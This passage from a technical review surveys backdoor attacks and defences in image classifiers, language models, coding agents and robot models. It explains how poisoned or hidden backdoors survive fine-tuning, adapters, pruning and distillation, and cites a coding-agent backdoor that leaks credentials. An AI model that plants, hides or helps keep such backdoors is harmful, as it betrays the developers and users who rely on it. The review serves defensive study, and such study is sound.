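| ImageNet100, Blended | 84.90%, 98.04% | 83.36%, 69.21% | 84.54%, 97.70% | 83.86%, 82.00% | 75.88%, 6.35% |

Weight symmetry kept the ASR below 15% in every test on these datasets, and none of the three older methods shown here came close. It lowered accuracy by two to three points in the CIFAR-10 rows and by six to nine in the ImageNet100 rows. Results also depend heavily on the test. FT-SAM left an ASR of 4.5% on the Blended backdoor in Iwahana and colleagues' experiments, with 10% of the images poisoned, but 49.36% here. In Peng and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests of this backdoor, all three older methods did worse with 1% of the images poisoned than with 5%, so an attacker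 may gain by poisoning fewer images.

Peng and colleagues also tested their repair in the situation a student's developer would face. They repaired a public image encoder that had a backdoor, then trained a new output layer for another task. For three such tasks, the ASR fell from about 99% to 4.44%, 1.68% and 10.26%. Accuracy fell by 5.6 and 3.6 points on the first two and rose by one point on the third. The repair needs no labels, but it does need some of the encoder's pretraining data. CLIP's training data are not public, so the researchers substituted about 120,000 captioned photographs from another collection.

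### Bringing a removed backdoor back

ASR depends only on which class gets the highest score. Suppose the trigger originally put the target class 6 points ahead of the correct one, and after the repair the target class falls 1 point short. ASR drops from 100% to 0%, but the trigger still shifts the scores toward the target class by most of the original amount. An attacker who can raise the target class's score by just over one more point can make the backdoor work again.

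In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-activation Attack* (2024), Zhu, Liang and Wu found that backdoors often lie dormant in repaired models, and that a small, carefully computed change to the original trigger can reactivate them. The attack exploits both defects a student can inherit, using an adversarial change to make up for what the repair removed. Someone who published a backdoored teacher still has the unrepaired version and can compute the change on it. Dunnett and colleagues now include this attack in tests of their own method.

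Removing a channel guards against this only if the backdoor depended on that channel alone. The repair by Iwahana and colleagues should leave some margin, since it trains the network to predict the correct label even when the features move by the full estimated shift. A modified trigger could still move the features further, or in a direction the estimate did not cover.

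## Language models and low-rank adapters

Most of the repairs described so far were tested on image classifiers with tens of millions of weights. The language models that developers download today usually have billions, and resetting part of one is riskier.

One reason is the amount of data used to train each weight. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule of thumb. Their largest model, with 13 billion weights, was therefore trained on about 260 billion tokens. A developer usually can't repeat such training, because she has neither the data nor the computing power. If she resets a weight that the model needed, the model can relearn only what her own small dataset teaches. Resetting 3% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight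 model, roughly the share that ReMoS reset in ResNet50, would mean resetting 210 million weights, nearly twice as many as BERT has in total.

It is also hard to tell which weights such a model doesn't need. ReMoS counts how often neurons fire on the developer's dataset, which makes sense if later inputs will resemble that dataset, as they would for a film-review classifier. But someone who fine-tunes a chat assistant on customer-service conversations may still expect it to answer a question in Portuguese or add up an invoice. The neurons for those tasks would look unused, just as a backdoor's would. Many recent language models also replace ReLU with smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero, so the count would depend heavily on the activation threshold.

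### Why an adapter can't erase a backdoor

Many developers don't change the teacher's weights at all. They train only a LoRA correction, also called an adapter, alongside each frozen weight matrix W₀. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, write the layer's output for an input x as

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is a d × r matrix and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. When W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

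Training never updates W₀, and weight decay doesn't shrink it, so a backdoor in W₀ is still there when training ends. The adapter can only counteract it by cancelling the trigger's effect. Suppose the trigger adds a vector u to the layer's input, and W₀u pushes the output 6 units towards the attacker's target. To cancel this, the adapter's output BAu would have to push it 6 units the other way.

Clean data don't train the adapter to do so. For one example, the gradients are

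∂L/∂B = δ(Ax)ᵀ,  ∂L/∂A = Bᵀδxᵀ

where δ is the error at the layer's output. Each row of the gradient for A is a multiple of the clean input x. If u is perpendicular to every clean input, plain gradient descent never changes Au, which keeps its random starting value. The adapter still adds BAu to the output when the trigger is present, but this is an accidental disturbance that could weaken the backdoor or strengthen it. Real triggers overlap somewhat with ordinary inputs, and Adam's rescaling breaks the exact result, so clean training can still weaken a backdoor in practice.

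Even if the adapter cancels the backdoor completely, removing it restores the backdoor. Developers often keep one base model and swap adapters for different tasks, and each new adapter starts from the same base weights W₀, which still contain the backdoor.

### What clean fine-tuning does to large models

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands to fix software. They planted a backdoor in three public coding models, using 2,345 pairs of examples with and without the trigger. The trigger was a certain comment in the code, which made the model issue a command that uploaded a credentials file to the attacker's server. They then trained each model as a developer would, on 5,000 trigger-free records of agents completing ordinary tasks. The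 attack success rate fell from 100% to 8% for the model with 3 billion weights, 20% for the 7-billion model and 7% for the 30-billion model.

That is a large drop, but an agent that tries to leak credentials one time in five is still dangerous. Training the 7-billion-weight model further on the same clean data did not remove the backdoor.

Next, Zhan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the agents for resolving software issues. This barely changed the ASR, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. The gradient argument suggests this is because the agents learn from their own attempts at clean tasks, so they never see the trigger or lose reward for responding to it. In a second test, with the comment placed as early as possible in each task, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the rise could be due to chance.

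Earlier, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied models with a backdoor that made them insert security flaws into code. As Zhan and colleagues recount, the backdoor survived reinforcement learning meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. In one configuration the flaws became slightly more frequent, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could reflect noise or the model's improved ability.

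An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in the teacher by poisoning its pretraining data, without access to its weights. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish in response to a trigger, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Much pretraining text comes from public websites, where an attacker could publish such documents.

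They also tested how long a backdoor lasts under clean pretraining. Starting from a half-trained copy of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, they trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. One backdoor initially faded faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. At Pythia's batch size of about two million tokens, 1,700 steps use more than three billion tokens, far more than most developers use for fine-tuning.

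Researchers proposing defences often include clean fine-tuning as a baseline, and their results vary widely. Chen and colleagues tested it on language models, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested it on models that describe images or answer questions about them (*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, 2026).

| Model | Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | Tested by |
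| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | Code comment | 100% | 20% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | Two words that must both appear | 100% | 100% | Chen and colleagues |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | Two words that must both appear | 100% | 88% | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | Rare word, planted by editing weights | 100% | 5.2% | Chen and colleagues |
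| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | Patch on an image | 99.4% | 98.4% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | Patch on an image | 99.8% | 59.0% | Yang and colleagues |

Model size can't explain the variation, since all of these models have 7 or 8 billion weights. How the attacker planted the backdoor may matter more. Clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated all three backdoors that Chen and colleagues planted in Llama-2 by editing a few layers, but had no effect on the two-word backdoor, which came from training on poisoned data. Training may spread a backdoor more widely through the network than editing does, but this explanation is incomplete at best, because another trained backdoor, in the model's lower layers, also fell from 73.8% to 3.4%.

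### Pruning attention heads

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways of pruning attention heads from a backdoored model. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that determine which other words the model draws on when it processes a word. The tests covered only BERT, although the title refers to LLMs. The defender needs clean labelled data but doesn't need to know the trigger or have a trusted copy of the model.

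In gradient-based pruning, she first fine-tunes the model on her clean data and measures the size of the loss gradient for a set of weights in each head. She removes the heads with the smallest gradients, a few at a time. When accuracy on held-out clean data falls below 85%, she restores the most important heads from the last step. Finally, she removes the same heads from the model she downloaded and fine-tunes it. The other strategies include choosing heads at random, by their uncertainty, or with a reinforcement-learning agent.

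Chapagain and colleagues used two triggers that are hard to spot: an unusual sentence structure and a writing style that imitates poetry or the Bible. The table shows the percentage of negative reviews that the model labelled positive when the trigger was present.

| Method | Sentence structure | Writing style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
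| Gradient-based pruning | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |

Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 achieved most of the reduction without pruning. For the style trigger, it did about as well as the best pruning strategy, although the pruned model was 1.5 points more accurate on clean reviews. Every method left more than a quarter of the triggered reviews mislabelled. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes on oddly worded text, but there is no comparison figure for a model without a backdoor.

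### Patronus: finding the trigger first

A defender who knew the trigger could train the model to ignore it. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to find the trigger in a downloaded language model before removing the backdoor. They study backdoors that an attacker plants before knowing the student's task, by training the teacher to produce a fixed set of features whenever a trigger word appears. Any classifier a developer later adds will then tend to give all texts containing that word the same label. The defender needs full access to the model and a small set of clean text, but no trusted copy of the model.

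The search looks for words that change the model's features in this unusual way. Zhao and colleagues compare features by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two sets of features point in exactly the same direction. When they added a trigger word to a text, the new features had a similarity of 0.97 to the original ones in a clean BERT model, but only 0.08 in a backdoored model. Different texts containing the trigger had a similarity of 0.99 to each other in the backdoored model, compared with 0.65 in the clean one.

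Patronus inserts several candidate words into clean texts. It computes a loss L that is low if texts with the same candidate have similar features, and if those features differ from the features of clean texts and of texts with other candidates. A word can't change gradually as a pixel can, so the method uses the gradient to estimate which replacement would lower the loss most:

new word = the w that minimises (e_w − e_t) · ∇L

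Here e_t is the embedding of the current candidate, e_w is the embedding of a possible replacement, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e_t. After repeating this step, Patronus accepts a word as a trigger if its similarity to clean text is below 0.4 and the similarity among texts that contain it is above 0.9.

The defender can then remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the student on correctly labeled texts that contain the discovered triggers. Alternatively, she can repair the teacher before choosing a task, by training it to give triggered texts the same features as their clean versions while keeping its features on clean text close to those of a frozen copy. Both methods activate the backdoor's neurons during training, as the reconstructed shift does in image classifiers.

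Patronus detected 435 of 436 backdoored models and flagged none of the 15 clean ones. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs), averaged over nine tasks, for one of the attacks on BERT.

| Treatment | Average ASR |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.0% |
| Pruning | 45.6% |
| Patronus, repair during fine-tuning | 11.0% |
| Patronus, repair before fine-tuning | 13.4% |
| Model that never had a backdoor | 11.5% |

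The clean model's attack success rate (ASR) isn't zero because the model sometimes makes the same mistakes without a backdoor. Patronus reduced the backdoored model's ASR to about that level, with little change in accuracy.

The search doesn't always find every trigger. For triggers made of whole words, it found 77% to 86% of them, depending on the attack. Zhao and colleagues argue that repairing the model against the triggers it finds also disables the rest, because all the triggers lead to the same region of feature space. But their search relies on different triggers producing clearly separate features, so repairing the model against one trigger may not disable another.

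The largest model they tested was GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion weights. On a tweet classification task, fine-tuning with the discovered triggers reduced one attack's success rate from 95.3% to 8.5%. Patronus searches for words, so it wouldn't find triggers like the sentence structures and writing styles used in the pruning experiments. Zhao and colleagues argue that style triggers change the text so much that a separate check on inputs could catch them.

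### Diluting the backdoor with a trusted copy

A developer who has a copy of the model from before the attack can use it to counter a backdoor without finding the trigger. Fine-mixing, which Zhiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, mixes the suspect model's weights with the clean pretrained weights, then fine-tunes the result on a small clean dataset. It also resets suspicious word embeddings to their pretrained values. This helps against rare trigger words, because fine-tuning on clean data can leave their embeddings unchanged.

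Lethe also mixes models. Chen and colleagues consider a company that sends a clean pretrained model and a dataset to an outside service for fine-tuning, and gets back a model with a backdoor. The company uses LoRA to fine-tune its own clean copy on about 10% of the data and merges it with the returned model. To see the effect, write the returned weights as W₀ + D, where D is everything the service changed. A weighted average of the two models gives

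t(W₀ + BA) + (1 − t)(W₀ + D) = W₀ + tBA + (1 − t)D

With t = 0.5, merging halves the service's changes, including any that form a backdoor. But it leaves W₀ at full strength, so it can't dilute a backdoor already in the pretrained model. By default, Lethe averages the weights along an arc instead of a straight line. The two methods give almost the same result when the models' weights point in nearly the same direction, as they usually do when both models were fine-tuned from the same base.

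Lethe also looks up keywords from the user's input in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and adds their definitions to the prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on classification with five models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, five backdoors and two datasets. It reduced the ASR to below 9% in all 50 cases. Most of the reduction came from merging. For Llama-2 with the two-word backdoor on film reviews, merging alone reduced the ASR from 100% to 8.9%, adding definitions alone reduced it to 94.8%, and both together reduced it to 6.6%. For chat, the hardest case was a backdoor with triggers spread over several turns, which still worked 16% of the time on the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model.

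Lethe's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning depends on the backdoor. On the same film-review task, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2 left lower ASRs than Lethe for two of the five backdoors and slightly higher ones for two others. The methods differed clearly only on the two-word backdoor, which ordinary fine-tuning left at a 100% ASR.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to counteract the merging by subtracting a clean model's weights from the backdoored model. This raised the ASR after Lethe from 1–9% to 9–15%, depending on the model.

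### Removing hijacked directions

OrthoPurify, by Yang and colleagues, uses the trusted copy to remove only part of the attacker's changes. They developed it for vision-language models, in which a small network translates image features from an image encoder into a form the language model can use. They call this network an adapter, but it is an ordinary part of the model, not a LoRA correction. In their main tests, the attacker fine-tunes only the adapter, and the defender has the adapter's clean pretrained weights and 64 clean examples.

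The defender subtracts the pretrained weights W_pre from the backdoored weights W_bd to find the attacker's update, ΔW. She then fine-tunes the pretrained weights on her clean examples for eight steps to get a second update for comparison. She uses singular value decomposition to find the ten input directions that each update affects most. If one of the attacker's directions is not close to any direction from the clean update, it may belong to the backdoor. In LLaVA-1.5, Yang and colleagues found that most of the attacker's directions were within 30° of those from clean fine-tuning, but each of six backdoors had one that was more than 70° away.

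The defender places every direction that is more than 50° away in the columns of a matrix D and removes it from the attacker's update:

W_pur = W_bd − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

These directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so DᵀD is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by D gives

W_pur·D = W_bd·D − ΔW·D = W_pre·D

The layer repaired by OrthoPurify therefore processes inputs along the removed directions exactly as the pretrained layer did, and keeps the effects of fine-tuning in all other directions. ReMoS instead resets chosen weights to zero.

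The table gives average ASRs over the six backdoors.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, captions | LLaVA-1.5, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 96.0% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 82.6% | 95.6% | 51.2% | 16.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 26.9% | 47.2% | 43.7% | 51.9% |
| ANP | 53.4% | 53.2% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

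Clean fine-tuning seems to work fairly well for Qwen3-VL on questions, but it reduced the average score on clean questions from 84.1% to 48.5%. OrthoPurify usually kept the clean score within a few points of the original. Its largest loss on questions was 8.8 points, for one backdoor in LLaVA-1.5.

All the attacks make the model output the same fixed phrase, so the ASR doesn't show whether the trigger still causes other errors. Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains a backdoor to stay close to the directions of benign fine-tuning. When they lowered the angle threshold from 50° to 20°, OrthoPurify still reduced the ASR to 0%. But they tested this on only one type of backdoor, and a defender would need to know to lower the threshold. They suggest using the lowest threshold that preserves accuracy on clean data.

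Fine-mixing, Lethe and OrthoPurify all need pretrained weights that the attacker hasn't changed. If an attacker has published an altered version of a well-known model, the developer can often download the original and use it as her trusted copy. But if the attacker trained the teacher from scratch, or poisoned its pretraining data as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained weights contain the backdoor too, and resetting the model to those weights would preserve it.

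### Partial resets in models with billions of weights

For text, Zhang and colleagues tested ReMoS only on BERT and RoBERTa. None of the later studies discussed here tests a ReMoS-style slice on a model with billions of weights, though some test related methods.

Chen and colleagues' baselines for Lethe included fine-pruning, which removed the least active 10% of channels in the last hidden layer, and Wanda, which removes the half of the model's weights with the smallest product of weight size and input activation. For Llama-2 on film reviews, the average ASR over five backdoors was 94.8% before repair, 41.6% after fine-pruning and 64.4% after Wanda. Neither method is a good substitute for ReMoS, because fine-pruning removes whole channels from one layer, and Wanda can keep a large weight whose input is only weakly active, which ReMoS would probably reset.

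The closest success at this scale is OrthoPurify. Yang and colleagues used it on a version of LLaVA in which the attacker had fine-tuned all 7.06 billion weights, and it reduced the ASR from 100% to 0% for both backdoors they tried. When the attacker had used LoRA instead, the ASR fell to 0% for one backdoor and 1.6% for the other. These results show that a partial reset can work in a large model if the defender has a trusted copy to guide it. ReMoS would have to choose weights without a trusted copy, so a test on a large language model should also measure performance on tasks outside the developer's dataset, where resetting the wrong weights would do the most damage.

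## Backdoors designed to survive retraining

Most of the attackers so far planted a backdoor without planning for any particular repair. An attacker who expects the developer to retrain the model can plant it where retraining is unlikely to disturb it. What matters is how a step of clean training affects the backdoor loss L_b, which is low when triggered inputs reliably produce the attacker's output. For a small step with learning rate η, Zhan and colleagues use an approximation that amounts to

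change in L_b ≈ −η · Σ_w g_b(w) · g_c(w)

where g_b(w) and g_c(w) are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss for weight w, and the sum covers every weight. If the sum is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens it.

Suppose a model has two weights, with backdoor-loss gradients of 0.5 and 0.2 and clean-loss gradients of 0 and 0.4. Multiplying the two gradients for each weight and adding the results gives 0.08, all of it from the second weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, one fine-tuning step on clean data therefore lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.008. ReMoS and fine-pruning try to identify weights like the first, which matter for the backdoor but not for clean inputs. An attacker who expects these defenses can build the backdoor from weights that also matter for clean inputs.

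### Hiding where fine-tuning changes little

A simpler option is to put the backdoor in the parts of a model that fine-tuning barely changes. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that output movements or read the robot's own position. Their attack, INFUSE, trains the backdoor into the stable parts and freezes the rest. The trigger is an everyday object, such as a blue mug on the table.

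The table shows attack success after a user has fine-tuned the model on clean data. BadVLA, an earlier attack, assumes the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning, so this test puts it at a disadvantage.

| Model | Test | INFUSE | BadVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO simulator | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO simulator | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA | SimplerEnv simulator | 91.7% | 39.4% |
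| OpenVLA | Real robot arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

A comparison within the same study gives better evidence that location matters. On OpenVLA, a backdoor in the stable parts scored 95.3% after fine-tuning, one spread over the whole model scored 42.2%, and one in the parts that change most scored 10.8%.

These scores don't measure whether the robot made the movement the attacker chose. They measure how far the trigger reduces the robot's success at its task:

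score = (1 − s_trigger / c_trigger) · (s_clean / c_clean)

Here s is the backdoored model's success rate, c is a clean model's, and the subscripts refer to scenes with and without the trigger. In one real-world task, putting an object into a box, the clean model succeeded only 18% of the time. The backdoored model succeeded 18% of the time without the mug and 2% with it. This drop of 16 percentage points gives a score of 88.9%.

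The formula also counts a general loss of skill as attack success. In one test with the backdoor placed in the parts that change most, the robot succeeded 76.0% of the time without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger did no harm, but the attack still scored 15.3%. INFUSE's results for OpenVLA in the simulator don't depend on this flaw, because task success fell from at least 92% without the trigger to at most 5.4% with it.

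Zhou and colleagues tested a defence that resets up to 20% of the model's modules, and the attack score fell only from 95.3% to 90.4%. Their account of the test doesn't identify which modules the defence reset, so we can't tell whether resetting the stable parts would help. They call the defence ΔW auditing, which suggests that it looks at how much the weights changed. If it resets the modules that change most during fine-tuning, it resets the wrong ones for this attack.

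Resetting the stable parts to random values would almost certainly remove the backdoor, but it would also discard the image and language processing the developer downloaded the model for. Resetting them to trusted values seems more promising if she has a copy from before the attack. ReMoS would reset only the weights that her data rarely activate. That might work if the backdoor depends on a few neurons specific to the mug, but it may miss a backdoor that depends on features such as colour and shape, which also help the robot recognise other objects.

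Zhou and colleagues suggest that future defences could look for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This seems unlikely to distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, because the researchers chose modules that change little in clean models too. A developer could instead train these modules with a higher learning rate, though this could damage what the modules have already learned.

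### Making clean training reinforce the backdoor

An attacker can also try to make the sum in the formula positive. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) present P-Trojan, an attack that chooses trigger words so that learning the backdoor and learning the clean task push the model in similar directions. They measure this similarity as the cosine similarity of the two gradients at the model's last layer. For an ordinary trigger of rare words, it was 0.20, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. For P-Trojan's trigger, it was 0.60, and the success rate stayed at 100%.

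The approximation can't fully explain this difference. A similarity of 0.20 is also positive, so clean training should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor too. This may be partly because P-Trojan compares gradients with respect to the last layer's outputs, whereas the formula uses gradients with respect to the weights. Gradients also change over many steps of training.

In a longer test, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, first on clean film reviews and then on mathematics and programming with some film reviews mixed in. P-Trojan's attack success rate (ASR) was still 99% to 100% at the end. The ordinary backdoor's ASR ended at 0% and 2% on the two larger models, although on one it had started at only 46%.

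The results depend on how the developer carries out the second stage. The table shows results for the model with 1.5 billion weights, which classified 94.3% of clean film reviews correctly before this stage.

| Second-stage training | ASR | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights, no film reviews | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| All weights, film reviews mixed in | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
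| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that protecting the model's old skills also protects the backdoor. They reach the same conclusion in theory by assuming that the loss on the clean task doesn't rise. But a developer who builds a student for a new task may not care about the old one. She could leave out the film reviews here, because the model did about as well on mathematics and programming without them. The trigger still worked on two thirds of the film reviews, however.

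Zhan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of matching gradients from the effect of a backdoor's strength. They defined strength by how low the backdoor's loss is before fine-tuning, and compatibility by how far the clean gradient points along the backdoor's gradient. With compatibility held close to zero, the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%, so strength alone can account for a good deal of persistence. With strength held roughly constant, higher compatibility generally increased persistence too.

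The PersistBD attack increases both properties in a coding agent that already has a backdoor. For the 7-billion-parameter model, PersistBD raised the attack success rate from 20% to 74% when measured after supervised fine-tuning, and the rate was 76% after reinforcement learning. The gains were smaller for the 3-billion model, from 8% to 21%, and for the 30-billion model, from 7% to 37%.

Planting the original backdoor also damaged the largest model's performance. It resolved 20 of 300 software issues, compared with 101 for the clean model. A developer who compared the download with the original model's published results would notice the drop. The same comparison would not reveal any damage to the 7-billion-parameter model, because its clean version resolved none of the issues before fine-tuning.

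Gradient matching is a problem for any method that resets only unused weights. A weight with no clean gradient adds nothing to the sum, so a positive sum has to come from weights that are active on clean data, which ReMoS tends to keep. Resetting the unused weights could still break the backdoor if the backdoor also needs some of them, but only testing ReMoS on a gradient-matched backdoor would show whether it does.

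### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

A cautious developer may examine or repair a downloaded model before fine-tuning it. Yao and colleagues recommended trying the attack on the teacher to find out which layers to retrain. This assumes that a backdoor already works in the teacher.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until the developer fine-tunes the model. The attacker trains an image encoder on the backdoor together with a task like the one the developer is likely to choose, then trains it to stop responding to the trigger. When the developer fine-tunes the encoder on clean data, it responds to the trigger again. Jin and colleagues say they have not established why this happens.

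In one test, the developer fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet50 to sort aerial photographs into 45 classes. The attack success rate was 0.01% before fine-tuning and 87.05% afterwards. The low initial rate is weak evidence that the backdoor was dormant, because the model also classified only 2% of ordinary photographs correctly at that stage. Standard detectors did no better once the backdoor was active. Neural Cleanse, for example, flagged only one of five fine-tuned models and identified the wrong classes as targets, and DECREE flagged none.

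Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor had an attack success rate of only 2.3% in the same test, close to chance for 45 classes. This agrees with their finding that training enough layers removes the backdoor. The result also makes it more likely that the backdoor that survived full fine-tuning in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was of a different kind.

Jin and colleagues also tried fine-pruning, both on the released encoder and on the finished student.

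| Treatment | Accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 92.9% | 87.1% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 92.2% | 60.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then pruning | 61.7% | 20.1% |
| Fine-tuning, pruning, more fine-tuning | 92.4% | 47.6% |

Pruning removed the least active 20% of channels in each of the later convolutional layers. This version of the method uses a fixed gate to hold each pruned channel's output at zero. If the gates stayed in place during the later fine-tuning, the backdoor must have come back through channels that pruning had kept. That suggests the backdoor was partly in rarely used channels and partly in channels the task needs, so ReMoS might weaken it without removing it.

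MIMIC, a repair that trains the suspect encoder to imitate a reference encoder, brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 4%. After further clean fine-tuning, the ASR rose to between 7% and 20% when the reference was clean, and to between 25% and 47% when it was a pruned copy of the suspect model. A developer who repairs a teacher and then fine-tunes it therefore can't rely on an ASR measured right after the repair. Jin and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive distillation.

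One defence, CLIP-Inspector, did work, but it is specific to CLIP. It reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP models, lowered the attack success rate to 2.15%, which is about the level of chance, and kept accuracy at 95%.

The attack's main weakness is that the attacker has to predict the developer's task. Jin and colleagues measured this by counting only images from other classes that the trigger moved into the attacker's class. An attacker who prepared a ResNet50 with one collection of aerial photographs still changed 87% of the answers when the developer used another collection. When the attacker prepared a different encoder for photographs of house numbers and the developer fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, the share of changed answers fell from 45% to 0.04%.

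The developer's own data can also disable the backdoor by accident. In one experiment, her training set included images that the attacker had used for poisoning, but with correct labels and no trigger. The trigger changed only 6% of answers when her set contained three quarters of the attacker's images, and no answers when it contained all of them. She can't count on this, since she doesn't know which images the attacker used.

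### Using features that the clean task needs

Distillation into a fresh network should remove a backdoor whose trigger never appears in clean data. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using a trigger pattern that many clean images already contain.

The ImageNet experiments tested two kinds of pattern, the appearance of a small patch in the corner of the image and the broad distribution of light and dark across it. The attacker finds a common version of the pattern and trains the teacher to assign the attacker's label to images that contain it. Because ordinary images often contain the pattern, a student trained on the teacher's outputs for them is repeatedly exposed to the backdoor. To attack a new image, the attacker replaces the corresponding part of it with the same pattern.

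Four ordinary backdoors worked on 96% to 100% of triggered images in the teacher but on less than 1% in the distilled student. The backdoors of Lee and colleagues kept an attack success rate of 94.83% to 98.96% after distillation, depending on the pattern and the pair of networks. When the student had a different architecture from the teacher, the rate was still 85% to 96%. These backdoors reduced the teacher's accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 73.1% for the corner patch and to 74.6% for the light pattern, because the teacher mislabels ordinary images that happen to match the trigger.

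Changing the images used for distillation didn't reliably help. Students trained on synthetic computer graphics reached only about 15% accuracy on ImageNet, but had ASRs of 95% and 100%. Only using images from 50 ImageNet classes that did not include the attacker's target class worked. The ASR was 0% for both patterns, compared with 95% and nearly 100% when the target class was among the 50.

Lee and colleagues attribute the zero to the remaining images no longer exposing the backdoor. But they also found that images matching the corner patch are spread fairly evenly over the classes, so many of them should remain. A simpler explanation would be that the student had no output for the missing class, or never learned to use it. If so, the result resembles what happens to any backdoor tied to an output class when a developer replaces the output layer. That would be reassuring for developers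 who distil a student for an unrelated task, but the test doesn't show whether the teacher's internal features could still pass on the backdoor.

A developer with labelled data can also rely less on the teacher. In the main tests, 70% of the training loss came from matching the teacher's answers and 30% from matching the correct labels. An even split cut the ASR of the corner patch from 95% to 53% and raised the student's accuracy by 1.5 points, but the light pattern still worked 95% of the time.

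To see why these backdoors carry over, Lee and colleagues found the channels that contribute most to the attacker's class when the trigger is present. They then ranked these channels against the others by how much they contribute on 20,000 clean images. The table gives the teacher's results as percentiles, so a low number means the channels contribute little on clean images.

| Backdoor | Top four channels | Top eight channels |
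| --- | --- | --- |
| Small patch (BadNets) | 19.6 | 16.4 |
| Faint overlay (Blend) | 21.2 | 21.8 |
| Reflection (Refool) | 9.9 | 5.7 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Natural corner patch | 79.4 | 56.0 |
| Natural light pattern | 28.3 | 51.8 |

If these channels are typical, selecting weights by relevance would probably preserve both natural backdoors. The weights that ReMoS resets in ResNet50 seem to lie mostly in the least-used quarter of the network, which includes the channels of all four ordinary backdoors but not those of the natural ones. This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues didn't test a slicing method. The percentiles also measure how strongly a channel contributes, whereas ReMoS counts how often its neurons fire. The evidence is weaker for the light pattern, because its top four channels rank only slightly above those of the faint overlay.

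They did test fine-tuning, fine-pruning and CLP, which removes channels with large weights. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning used 1% of the training data. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR).

| Network and backdoor | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | CLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, BadNets | 76.5%, 99.1% | 52.5%, 0.7% | 70.2%, 0.0% | 74.2%, 0.0% |
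| ResNet50, Blend | 76.0%, 99.9% | 68.4%, 99.9% | 71.1%, 99.5% | 66.5%, 87.9% |
| ResNet50, corner patch | 73.1%, 100% | 71.4%, 35.2% | 65.5%, 43.6% | 78.4%, 0.0% |
| ResNet50, light pattern | 74.6%, 100% | 69.1%, 99.8% | 68.3%, 100% | 73.9%, 99.9% |
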